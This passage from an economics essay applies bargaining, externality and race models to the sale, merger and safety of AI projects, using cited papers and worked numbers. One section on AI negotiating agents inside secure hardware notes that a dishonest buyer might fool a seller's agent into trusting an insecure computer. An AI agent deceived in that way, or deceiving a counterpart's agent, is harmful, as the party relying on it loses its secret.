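| Full information | B's value is higher | 50% | 100% |
| Sealed offers, average price | B's value is higher by at least 25 | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 | A's value is below 50 and B's above it | 25% | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | B's value is higher by at least 50 | 12.5% | 50%, including the broker's profit |

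The theorem depends on how the parties value money. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if growing richer changes how much they value the object enough. This might apply to a founder whose whole fortune is in one company, but it is less likely to apply to two corporations whose shareholders own hundreds of other stocks.

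Having many buyers and sellers also helps. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) cites a calculation by other economists that a market with six buyers and six sellers of the same good achieves more than 99% of the possible gains from trade when valuations are uniformly distributed. Leading AI projects are too few and too different from one another to form a market like that.

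### Used cars

The 16% loss comes from two invented value ranges, so real losses could be larger or smaller. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, measured them in the American wholesale market for used cars, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. Each car first goes through an auction in which the seller has a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below the minimum, the highest bidder and the seller can bargain. Larsen had about 265,000 records of this bargaining, including the offers in talks that failed.

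Nobody records what a car is worth to each side, so Larsen inferred it. The auction prices showed the spread of buyers' values. Each auction price also served as the first offer to the seller. A seller who accepts it values the car at no more than that price, and one who makes a counter-offer or walks away gives some information about the lower limit. This method gives only a range for sellers' values, but Larsen didn't have to guess people's bargaining strategies.

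About 35% of the negotiations failed. By most of Larsen's estimates, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did in more than half of these failures. Because of these lost sales, buyers and sellers missed out on 17% to 23% of the possible gains for cars offered by dealers, and 12% to 20% for cars offered by large institutions.

Private information alone explains very little of this. Larsen calculated that, given what each side was hiding, the best possible bargaining rules would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation on dealers' cars. The actual loss was $422 to $1,139. Most sellers valued their cars at well below what buyers would pay, so the overlap that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on was small. The rest of the loss came from the way people bargained. Larsen suggests that the parties may have settled into unproductive habits, or that alternating offers may be a poor procedure.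 The theoretically best rules may also be too complicated to use. Larsen adds that hidden values are still the underlying cause of these problems, because people who knew each other's values would have little to haggle over.

Improving how the two sides negotiate can recover some of the loss. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied used-car negotiations in which a mediator employed by a third company relayed the offers by phone. The best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. They did it by helping the two sides agree faster, not by pressing people who disagreed to keep talking.

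Finding the right buyer before bargaining matters even more. When Larsen simulated bargaining between a seller and a random buyer instead of the highest bidder, the loss rose to between 39% and 45%. A developer that negotiates privately with one potential buyer takes a similar risk, although that buyer is seldom random. I would be surprised if the same percentages held for AI developers, because used-car dealers bargain every week and can buy a similar car tomorrow, while AI developers are rarely sold and have no close substitutes.

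### Owners who share a project

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that one side owns everything at the start. Cramton and colleagues studied the case where the parties own the object together and one buys the others out. They found that partners can often do this efficiently, even though each keeps private what the object is worth to it.

A sole owner knows it can only sell, so it always has a reason to overstate what the project is worth to it. An owner with half the project may end up either buying or selling. If it overstates its value, it may have to buy the other half at too high a price, and if it understates it, it may have to sell its own half too cheaply.

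Some algebra shows how equal the shares must be when there are two owners, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose both report honestly and the one with the higher value gets the whole project. An owner with value *v* then gets it with probability *v*. If *v* rises slightly, the owner's expected payoff rises by *v* times the increase, because the owner benefits from the increase only if it gets the project. Adding up these increases from *v* = 0 gives an expected payoff of *c* + *v*²/2, where *c* is the payoff of an owner with a value of zero.

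An owner who refuses to take part keeps a share *r*, worth *r·v*, so the benefit of taking part is *c* + *v*²/2 − *r·v*. This benefit is smallest, at *c* − *r*²/2, when *v* equals *r*, because an owner with that value expects to end up with the share it started with. To guarantee that everyone takes part, *c* must be at least *r*²/2 for each owner.

The project has to pay for all this. The higher of the two values is 2/3 on average. The *v*²/2 terms average 1/6 per owner, or 1/3 in total, which leaves 1/3 for the two *c*'s. The owners can therefore separate efficiently only if

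*r*₁²/2 + *r*₂²/2 ≤ 1/3, or *r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 2/3.

Cramton and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist whenever this condition holds. With equal shares, the squares add up to 0.5, which is below the limit. The condition fails once one owner has more than about 79%. With a sole owner, the squares add up to 1, and the *c*'s require 1/2 when only 1/3 is available. The missing 1/6 is the outside subsidy from the earlier example.

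The rules of the buyout matter too. Cramton and colleagues propose a bidding game in which the smaller owner first pays the larger one. Suppose X owns 70% of a project that it values at 50, and Y owns 30% and values the whole project at 100. If each owner's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, Y first pays X 10. Each owner then bids the square of its value divided by 200, which is 12.5 for X and 50 for Y, and pays its bid to the other. Y gets the project because it bid more. It has paid X a net 47.5 for a stake that was worth 35 to X, and both are better off. But if Y's value had been 80, X would have received only 29.5 and lost by the deal. Each owner is sure to gain only on average, so both must commit to the scheme before they see each other's bids.

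An ordinary auction without the advance payment works only if neither owner has more than 57.7%. A common clause in partnership contracts, which lets one owner name a price and makes the other choose whether to buy or sell at it, can fail even when the owners have equal shares. Suppose each owner's value for the whole project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An owner who values it at 80 does best to name a price of 65. If the other owner values it at 70, that owner will buy, and the project will go to the partner who values it less.

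The research grew out of the FCC's plan to give away mobile-phone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each applicant in effect owned an equal share of the licence. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the applicants should have formed a single group, which was certain to win, and then bid against one another for the licence. Once a lottery has made one applicant the sole owner, private information hinders every resale. The same reasoning suggests that two AI developers who start a joint project should agree at the outset on how one will buy out the other.

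The result is much less informative about the AI companies that already have several owners. The 26% stake that the OpenAI Foundation held in 2025 looks safely within the limits for two owners, but OpenAI has many other shareholders, including Microsoft. More importantly, in the model an owner with a 26% share has only 26% of the project to bargain with. The foundation's power over the board means that nobody can take control without its consent, so its position is closer to a sole owner's. The foundation would also struggle to buy out everybody else, whereas every partner in the model has enough cash to do so. The financial stake of Anthropic's co-founders is also a poor guide to their bargaining position.

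The model also assumes that what one partner knows has no bearing on what the project is worth to the other. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys research that drops this assumption and finds that unequal information then becomes a major obstacle, whereas the main obstacle in the original model is unequal shares. If one partner runs the laboratory and the other only supplies money, equal shares don't give the investor the other partner's knowledge of what is wrong with the latest AI model.

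### Projects of hidden quality

A seller usually knows things that would change a buyer's valuation. Benchmark scores are public, but A may also know that its latest training run has failed, or that its best researchers are about to leave. *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) examines this kind of problem with a takeover puzzle, which *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes in detail.

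A company is worth somewhere between 0 and 100 to its present owner, with every figure equally likely. Only the owner knows the figure. The company is worth 1.5 times that figure to the buyer. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least as high as the company's value to the owner.

An offer of 60 loses money on average, even though the average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer. The owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. The companies the buyer gets are therefore worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who loses an average of 15. More generally, an offer of *p* attracts companies worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 0.75*p* to the buyer. Every positive offer therefore loses money on average, so a rational buyer offers nothing.

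This failure is worse than the one in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example. Both sides know that a sale would always increase the company's value by half, yet no sale takes place. An offer could break even only if the buyer would at least double the company's value.

Partial information brings back some trade, but mainly in the weakest projects. Suppose an inspection proves only that the company is worth at least 20 to its owner. The buyer's best offer is now 40. Only owners whose companies are worth between 20 and 40 accept, so the worst quarter of the possible companies change hands. If the inspection proved that the company was worth at least 60, the best offer would be 100 and every owner would sell.

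People do not behave as the theory recommends. More than 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive offer, and most offers were between 50 and 75, whether or not the subjects were playing for money. In an experiment Thaler reports, 69 business students played the game 20 times and saw their profit or loss after each round, but only five learned to offer a dollar or less. Professionals may make the same mistake, because construction managers did no better than students in a laboratory auction with a similar trap. The experimenters thought the managers relied on rules of thumb from their own trade, which were no use in a new setting, and buying a leading AI developer is something few executives have done even once.

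These mistakes can improve who ends up in control. In the puzzle, the company is always worth more to the buyer, so a buyer who overpays loses money, but the company still goes to the better operator. However, a buyer who underestimates hidden problems may just as easily take over a project it cannot run well.

The buyer can also protect itself by changing the form of payment. If B pays with 80% of the project's future earnings instead of cash, an owner whose project is worth *v* receives 0.8 × 1.5*v*, or 1.2*v*, and B keeps 0.3*v*. Both gain whatever *v* is, because the payment is smaller if the project is worth less. But giving away so much of the earnings would leave B with little reason to run the project well. Payment in B's own shares is easier to arrange, but A then has to worry that B is hiding something that makes those shares worth less.

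### Research secrets

Inspection solves the problem of hidden quality only if the seller can allow it. With a research secret, such as a cheaper way to train a model, inspection may reveal everything the buyer would be paying for. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers won't pay for an idea until they know what it is, and by then they no longer need to pay.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of this problem. An idea is worth $500 million if a buyer invests in it and $200 million if its inventor develops it alone. (The figures are mine; the model uses letters.) The buyer can use any part the inventor reveals for free, so the inventor reveals nothing and develops the idea alone. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after misuse has occurred, and the inventor has to discover it and prove it in court. Proof is especially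 hard in AI, since a rival can use a training method inside its own data centre without showing it to anyone.

Even a hint can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where knowing only that a controlled chain reaction was possible would have saved rival programmes from wasting time on dead ends. Similarly, if a developer proves that it can halve its training costs without explaining how, its rivals learn that it is worth spending money to look for a method.

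Their solution combines AI negotiators with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data inside. The deal has five steps:

1. The inventor and the buyer each appoint an AI agent that runs inside the protected environment.
2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the secret.
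3. The inventor's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, which judges what it is worth.
4. The agents bargain over the price.
5. If they agree, the system releases the secret and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything.

In the model, the agents split the gain equally. The inventor with the $500 million idea gets $350 million, the $200 million it could have earned alone plus half of the extra $300 million. The buyer keeps $150 million. The inventor can reveal the whole idea because it now loses nothing if the negotiation fails.

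The scheme relies on secure hardware, and Stephenson and colleagues accept that real hardware is not perfectly secure. They suggest splitting the secret among five cloud companies so that at least three would have to conspire to steal it. The companies will not conspire if the expected penalty exceeds their gain. If a conspiracy has a 4.4% chance of being detected, and detection would cost each company $7.5 billion in lost business, the system can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. The detection figure assumes that a conspiracy of three is much easier to spot than three separate break-ins. Without that assumption, the same formula gives a limit of about $340 million.

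Either limit would cover many individual research ideas, but both are far too low for a project worth $60 billion. Stephenson and colleagues say that the owner of a more valuable secret could reveal just part of it. That works if the secret divides neatly, but half of a training recipe may be useless to the buyer, or may be enough for a good research team to work out the rest.

The agents also have to be competent. Stephenson and colleagues claim that budget caps and minimum prices preserve most of the gains even when the agents make mistakes. The caps do limit how much a buyer can overpay. But in their detailed example, half of the deals fail because the buyer's agent aims for exactly the price that the seller's agent will accept and is equally likely to err in either direction. Many of these deals would go through if the seller's agent accepted any offer better than keeping the project,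 but the seller would get a lower price.

Judging a research secret may be harder than agreeing on a price. A new training method might look excellent in a small test but fail in a large model, so the buyer's agent might need to run an expensive experiment inside the protected environment. The seller's agent must be confident that the environment is real before it reveals anything. In the tests in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the model playing the seller's agent received only its instructions and a message from the buyer. An agent in that position can't examine the hardware, so a dishonest buyer might persuade it that an ordinary computer is secure.

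Finally, the model assumes that once the buyer's agent has seen the secret, both sides know what it is worth to each of them. But a training method's value to B depends on B's own computers, customers and unpublished research. B has every reason to understate that value, and can instruct its agent to do the same. Secure hardware can stop B from stealing A's secret but can't make B reveal how much it would pay, so the agents would still face the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

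## What if other firms or the public bear the cost?

Even when A and B know each other's values and can agree on a price, they bargain only over their own gains and losses and ignore the harm to outsiders, which is $10 billion if A controls the project and $70 billion if B does. Economists call an effect on someone outside a deal an externality. The outsiders may be the public or rival firms, and harm to each group distorts a sale in a different way.

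### Charging for harm

Pigou's preferred remedy is to make each operator pay for the harm it causes. If A must pay 10 and B must pay 70, the project is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. B can no longer make an offer that A would accept. If B already has the project, A can buy it for anything between 30 and 50. Trade now leaves the project with the operator that would produce more social value with it, whoever has it first.

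A charge also gives the operator a reason to be careful. Suppose B could spend 15 on safeguards that cut its harm from 70 to 20. B wouldn't buy them without a charge, but with one it does, and the project is worth 100 − 15 − 20 = 65 to B. That is more than A's 50, so the sale goes ahead after all, and society gains 15.

The charge has to differ between the two firms. If a government charged each firm 40, the average of the two harms, the project would be worth 20 to A and 60 to B, and B would still buy it. B's private value is 40 higher than A's, so B's charge must exceed A's by more than 40 to change the result.

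### Harm that is too large or too uncertain

A government that cannot estimate the harm in advance can wait for an accident and make the operator pay for the damage. Suppose the harm is the $1,000 billion accident, which has a 1% chance of happening under A and a 7% chance under B. If both firms could pay in full, they would expect to pay $10 billion and $70 billion, and liability would work as well as the charge.

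But a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a court could collect at most 300 from either firm, A would expect to pay 3 and B 21. The project would be worth 57 to A and 79 to B, so B would buy it.

| Rule | Worth to A | Worth to B | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 60 | 100 | B |
| Charge equal to each firm's harm | 50 | 30 | A |
| Charge of 40 for either firm | 20 | 60 | B |
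| Liability, with at most 300 to collect | 57 | 79 | B |

If each firm can pay at most *K*, the project is worth 60 − 0.01*K* to A and 100 − 0.07*K* to B. It is worth more to A only if *K* is more than about 667. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is above that threshold, but it depends on future earnings, and much of it would probably disappear after an accident on this scale.

Liability can even favour the wrong bidder. If A could pay for the whole loss of 1,000 and B for only 300 of it, the project would be worth 50 to A and 79 to B. B can bid more, partly because it would leave its victims with most of the loss. A rich company could get the same advantage by putting the project into a subsidiary with few assets.

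Compulsory insurance would turn the possible loss into a yearly premium, but an insurer has to know the risk to set the premium, and so does a government that charges in advance. If they put A's risk at 1%, A keeps the project only if they put B's above 5%. If they put B's at 4%, B would be charged 40 and would outbid A by 60 to 50. Nobody has a record of trillion-dollar AI accidents that could show whether B's risk is 4% or 7%.

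### Paying to keep a rival out

A sale can also harm other firms, and unlike the public, they are often rich enough to bid. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed how such bids can keep a new technology away from a newcomer. Suppose one firm has a market to itself and earns 100. A newcomer wants to buy a project that would let it compete, after which each firm would earn 40. The newcomer will pay up to 40 for the project. The incumbent will pay up to 60, because its profit would otherwise fall from 100 to 40.

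The incumbent wins the project even if it has no use for it. As Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) summarise the result, buying a patent to block a competitor pays whenever the patent costs less than the profit the purchase saves, and the owner may then neither use the patent nor license it.

The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because two competing firms together earn less than a monopolist. Customers, however, gain more from competition than the firms lose. In a standard textbook market with straight-line demand and no production costs, where a monopolist earns 100, two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce earn about 44 each. Competition therefore lowers the firms' combined profit by about 11 and makes customers about 39 better off. A purchase that prevents competition benefits both the buyer and the seller but reduces total social value by about 28.

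Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on an unstated assumption that patents can't be sold later. If the newcomer wins the patent, the two firms together earn 80 as competitors but 100 if one buys the other out, so a buyout gives them an extra 20 to share. If they split it equally, each ends up with 50. The newcomer therefore gains 50 by winning, and the incumbent loses 50 if the newcomer wins. These two amounts are equal however the firms split the 20. Neither firm has more at stake, so the one that can develop the technology more cheaply wins the race.

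Resale therefore puts the research in better hands but doesn't help customers, because the market ends up with one seller either way. It also works only if the authorities allow the buyout. If they would block it, the incumbent again has 60 at stake and the newcomer 40.

A second objection is that research is uncertain. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, concluded that the incumbent will patent an innovation less than half the time. A monopolist earns good profits while it waits, and a new product would partly replace its old one, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer with no existing profits to lose. This is a good reason to worry less about monopolists winning research races, but it is less reassuring about the sale of an existing project, which the highest bidder is certain to get.

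The number of incumbents probably matters more in AI, where several large developers already compete. Suppose two incumbents would each lose 60 if a newcomer bought a project, while the newcomer values it at 40. Either incumbent would gain by outbidding the newcomer, but each would prefer the other to pay. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) shows that at least one incumbent will sometimes stay out of such an auction. One may pay while the other benefits for free, or both may risk staying out, in which case the newcomer will sometimes win.

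Selling a project in parts does not necessarily let more firms in. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe an auction of four blocks of radio frequencies in which each bidder may buy one or two, and the same reasoning applies to blocks of computing capacity. Suppose a firm with two blocks earns 50 against one competitor, while a firm with one block earns 20 against two. A firm that can keep a third firm out by buying a second block would pay up to 30 for it, but the third firm would pay only 20, so two firms buy all four blocks. The seller may get a better price, but only because customers will pay more later.

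### A third bidder

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales in which a buyer that doesn't get the object cares who does. We can extend the example by adding a third developer, C, and ignoring public harm. C would earn only 50 from A's project, but it would lose 60 of its existing profits if B got the project.

If C expects B to win otherwise, it will bid up to 110, which is the 50 it would earn plus the 60 it would avoid losing. B will bid no more than 100, so C can win at, say, 105, even though it would earn less from the project than either A or B. C loses 55 by paying 105 for something worth 50 to it, but it would have lost 60 if B had won. C would have preferred that A had never put the project up for sale.

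| | A keeps it | B buys it | C buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm in control | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| C's loss of existing profits | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Total for the three firms | 60 | 40 | 50 |

C's high bid is partly justified. Once C's lost profits count, the three firms are better off in total with C in control than with B, though they are best off if A keeps the project. But C may lose profits because B would offer customers something better. If B's control would be worth 30 to customers, the total under B would be 40 + 30 = 70, and B would be the best controller. A seller who looks only at the bids cannot tell whether customers would gain from B's control.

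The bids also depend on what each firm expects the others to do. If C thought A would keep the project whenever C didn't buy it, C would offer only 50. Jehiel and Moldovanu give an example in which the same auction can have two different results, depending only on the firms' expectations. Suppose three firms each value a project at 50. Firms 1 and 2 are direct competitors, and each loses 60 if the other wins. Firm 3 loses 30 if either of them wins, and each of them loses 20 if firm 3 wins. If firms 1 and 2 bid against each other, one of them wins at 110. But if firm 2 expects firm 3 to win, it expects to lose only 20 and stays out. Firm 1 then bids 70, and firm 3 outbids it and pays that price.

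The same fears can affect the sale of part of a project. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) includes competition for star baseball players and economics professors among its examples, and competition for leading AI researchers is similar. A developer might pay a researcher far more than they would add to its own work, to stop a rival from hiring them.

### Payment for not selling

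A can do even better by keeping the project. C would pay up to 60 to make sure B never gets it, and A would still have a project worth 60, for a total of 120. A could get no more than 110 by selling to C or 100 by selling to B.

Jehiel and colleagues took their title from a real case of this kind. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared they might spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine also had other reasons to disarm, including upkeep that one estimate put at more than $5 billion a year. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their model adds an economic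 element to the explanation.

For the scheme to work, C must believe that A would sell to B if C refused to pay, and that A won't take the 60 and then sell to B anyway for another 100. Ukraine could make its promise believable by destroying the missiles. A developer that deleted its weights would lose the 60 that the project is worth to it, so A needs a contract that a court would enforce.

If everyone knows all the values and A can make binding commitments, A's most profitable scheme leaves the project with the firm that produces the highest combined value for all three firms, which here is A. C is 60 poorer, but the project has not gone to a worse operator. This result no longer holds once firms have private information. In one example from Jehiel and colleagues, an owner has an object it cannot use, and there are two possible buyers. Each buyer's value for the object, and the harm it would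 do to the other buyer by winning, are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the buyer knows its own two figures.

The owner does best to sell only if a buyer's value exceeds 75. Without the harm, that threshold would be 50. Both buyers pay at least 37.5, even if they have no chance of winning, because the owner threatens to give the object to a buyer's rival if that buyer refuses to pay. The owner collects about 111 on average, more than any buyer could earn from the object. Without the harm, it would collect about 42.

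Much of the owner's income therefore comes from firms' fear of harm. The scheme also leads to bad decisions about whether to sell, because what a buyer will pay depends on its own gains, not on the harm it would do to others. The owner sells to a buyer who would gain 80 and cost the other firm 90, but refuses to sell if the best buyer would gain 70 and cost the other firm only 10.

### Why resale may not help

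If C buys the project for 105, it owns something worth 50 to itself and 60 to A. Both would gain if C sold it back to A for 55 and A kept it. But A could then sell it to B for 100, and C would lose the 60 it bought the project to protect. C will therefore keep the project unless A can make a binding promise not to sell to B. C won't sell to B either, since it would want at least 110.

Jehiel and Moldovanu studied this problem more generally in *Resale markets and the assignment of property rights* (1999). They found that an asset can end up with the same owner no matter who has it first, even when that result is inefficient. In the Coase theorem, the first owner doesn't affect the result because the parties always reach the best one. Jehiel and Moldovanu's finding means that getting the same result from any starting point is not evidence that the result is good.

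Jehiel and Moldovanu's later survey illustrates the result with four firms that can keep reselling an asset until a deadline, when its owner must use it. Nobody can make a binding promise about future sales.

| Final owner | Value to the owner | Losses to the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | 10.1 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Firm 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Firm 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

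Firm 1 is the best owner, but given enough rounds of trading, firm 2 always ends up with the asset. Suppose firm 1 has it just before the deadline. If firm 1 sells to firm 2, firm 2 gains 10.1, while firm 1 gives up 6.5 and suffers 1 of the losses, so together they gain 2.6. Firms 3 and 4 lose 3. They would pay 2.7 to prevent the sale if they had to, but firm 1 cannot make them pay. If it asks them for money and they refuse, the last chance to trade has passed and firm 1 still has the asset, which is what they want. So firm 1 sells to firm 2 instead. At earlier stages, firm 1 cannot sell a promise to keep the asset, because everyone knows it would break the promise later.

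If all four firms could veto any change of ownership, the best owner would end up in control. Firms 3 and 4 would block a sale to firm 2 unless they received at least 3, and the buyer and seller have only 2.6 to offer. But when values are private, every firm with a veto can hold out for a larger payment, as Georgia's farmers did. The model also assumes that there is a fixed deadline and a single asset, and that only the current owner can propose a deal. Later work by Armando Gomes and Jehiel found similar problems without these assumptions. In their version, the efficient arrangement lasts only if no group of firms can move away from it and leave another firm worse off without that firm's consent.

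### The AI layoff trap

Deals are even harder to reach when every firm harms every other firm a little. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies companies that replace workers with AI. The paper models the use of AI, not the sale of AI projects, but it tests whether firms can agree to limit a harm they all cause.

In the model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker saves on wages, but the worker then has less to spend, and every firm in the sector loses some sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears only its own share of those lost sales.

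In one illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The worker replaces 30% of the lost wage with other income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the sector, so the sector loses $35 of sales. With seven equal firms, each loses $5. Tasks also become harder to automate as a firm automates more of them, with the cost of fitting AI into the work rising from almost nothing for the first task to $100 for the last.

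A firm that looks after itself counts a net saving of 70 − 5 = $65 per task and automates 65% of its tasks, the point at which fitting AI into the next one would cost more than that. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales, leaving a net saving of $35, and would stop at 35%. A coalition of *M* firms out of *N* takes *M*/*N* of the loss into account and automates a share

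(*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*,

where *s* is the saving per task, ℓ is the sector's lost sales per task and *k* measures how quickly automation becomes harder. Firms outside the coalition stay at 65%.

| Firms in the coalition | Lost sales that each member counts, per task | Share of tasks that members automate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 65% |
| 4 | $20 | 50% |
| 6 | $30 | 40% |
| 7 | $35 | 35% |

Only a coalition of all seven firms holds automation to 35% of tasks, and each member would do better by leaving it. If each firm started with a wage bill of $100 million, each gains about $1.6 million compared with no automation when all seven automate 65% of their tasks, and $6.1 million when all stop at 35%. But a firm that breaks the agreement while the other six keep it gains $10.6 million.

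Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why private agreement falls short. First, each firm prefers to automate more whatever the others do, so talking doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Second, the harm is spread so thinly over so many firms that no single negotiation is worth the trouble. Third, a firm can't easily see how much work its rivals have automated, so it can't write a contract about it. Fourth, automation is expensive to reverse, so later punishment can't undo the damage from cheating.

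They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs, because the temptation would remain even if negotiation were free. That is true of informal promises, but the Coase theorem also assumes that the parties can enforce their agreements at no cost. If a court could observe automation and impose a large enough fine, all seven firms would be better off signing the contract. The difficulty of observing and punishing cheats is itself a transaction cost, so the model is better read as an explanation of why transaction costs would be so high than as evidence against the theorem.

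Bargaining between a firm and its own workers doesn't solve the problem either, even if every worker had an AI agent negotiating for them. Suppose workers win severance pay of $20 for each automated task. The firm's saving falls to $50. The sector's lost sales fall to $25, because workers spend half of the severance there. The gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly narrows from 30 percentage points to about 21. The rest of the loss falls on rival firms, which take no part in the bargaining.

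A tax of $30 per automated task would make each firm take into account the $30 of lost sales that it imposes on the other six, and they would all stop at 35%. The government would have to know how much each firm had automated, but it can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival could never see. Even if it set the tax at only $15, firms would stop at 50%, and they would recover three quarters of their lost profits if the government returned the revenue to them. In the sale from A to B, however, a charge that was too small could have no effect. B's charge should exceed A's by 60, and if the difference were only 30, B would still be the buyer.

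The size of the harm in this model is uncertain. If displaced workers soon found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting income losses. Their basic model also keeps output fixed while demand falls, so prices drop and the remaining customers get the same goods for less. The calculation includes the firms' lost revenue but not what those customers gain, so it probably overstates the loss to society.

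### What a merger leaves out

A merger avoids the difficulty of enforcing an agreement, because a single owner can give orders. If all seven firms merged, the owner would bear the whole loss of sales and automate 35% of the work. A merger can also solve the problem of the third bidder. If B and C belonged to the same company, that company would gain 40 by running A's project through B and 50 by running it through C. It would bid no more than 50, and A, which values the project at 60, would keep it.

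But the merged firm considers only its own profits. It has no reason to avoid raising prices unless it would lose so many customers that its profits fall. In the textbook market, merging the two competitors would raise their joint profit by 11 and cost customers 39.

A merged firm would also ignore workers' lost wages, except for the part that would return to it as sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish this loss from the harm that firms do to one another, which disappears when they all merge. The workers' loss doesn't depend on how many firms there are. In the same example, a planner who gave workers' income a weight of 20% and owners' profits 80% would stop at 17.5% automation, half the level that a merged firm would choose. Workers also spend money in other sectors, and a firm formed by a merger within one sector would ignore the sales lost elsewhere.

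A merger doesn't prevent harm to the public either. It might reduce the pressure on developers to race each other, but if A and B merged, the new firm would still choose between running the project A's way, worth 60 to it, and B's way, worth 100. Unless someone made it pay for the damage, it would choose B's way, which does the public 70 of harm, over A's, which does 10.

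## Should competing projects be combined under one controller?

If two competing developers merge, neither has to fear that the other will finish first. This is the main argument for putting competing projects under one controller, because that fear can make developers rush and neglect safety. Economists have built several models of such races, and the models differ on how much a merger would help.

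### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. A catastrophe caused by any firm hurts all of them.

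A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why the number of firms matters. In it, *n* firms share a fixed pool of resources equally, and each divides its share between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and delay costs nothing. The winner earns $100 billion if its AGI is safe, and the losers earn nothing. A catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if the winner spent everything on safety, and it rises steadily to 100% if the winner spent everything on speed.

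A firm that moves money from safety to speed raises its chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, but it makes its AGI more dangerous. When each of *n* firms spends a share (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its money on speed, none can gain by changing its own split.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected result for the winner ($ billion) | Expected result for each loser ($ billion) |
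|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 40 | – |
| 2 | 20% | 44% | 12 | −44 |
| 3 | 25% | 47.5% | 5 | −47.5 |
| 5 | 29% | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| 10 | 31% | 52% | −3 | −52 |

With more than five firms, even the winner should expect to lose money, but the firms race anyway. If one of the ten firms stays out, another will win, and the firm that stayed out expects to lose 52. If it races, it has a one-in-ten chance of the prize and expects to lose 47.

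Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find such a critical number of firms in their model. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they join the race, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using the mathematics of investment timing. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race at an expected loss.

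The result about mergers depends on the assumption by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that the industry's total resources are fixed. A merged firm then has everything its parts had, and the industry moves some resources from speed to safety. This assumption favors mergers, since researchers who leave the merged firm may found a rival.

In the model, giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can do more safety work alongside their other research, but more dangerous when the number is above it. A cap on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

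### How much difference does one rival make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race during a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computers to use for capability research. Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety but also means more months of running dangerous models.

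A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces danger by enough. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If one rule set the pace for every lab, the month would have to reduce cumulative hazard by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A lab racing against others requires a reduction of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

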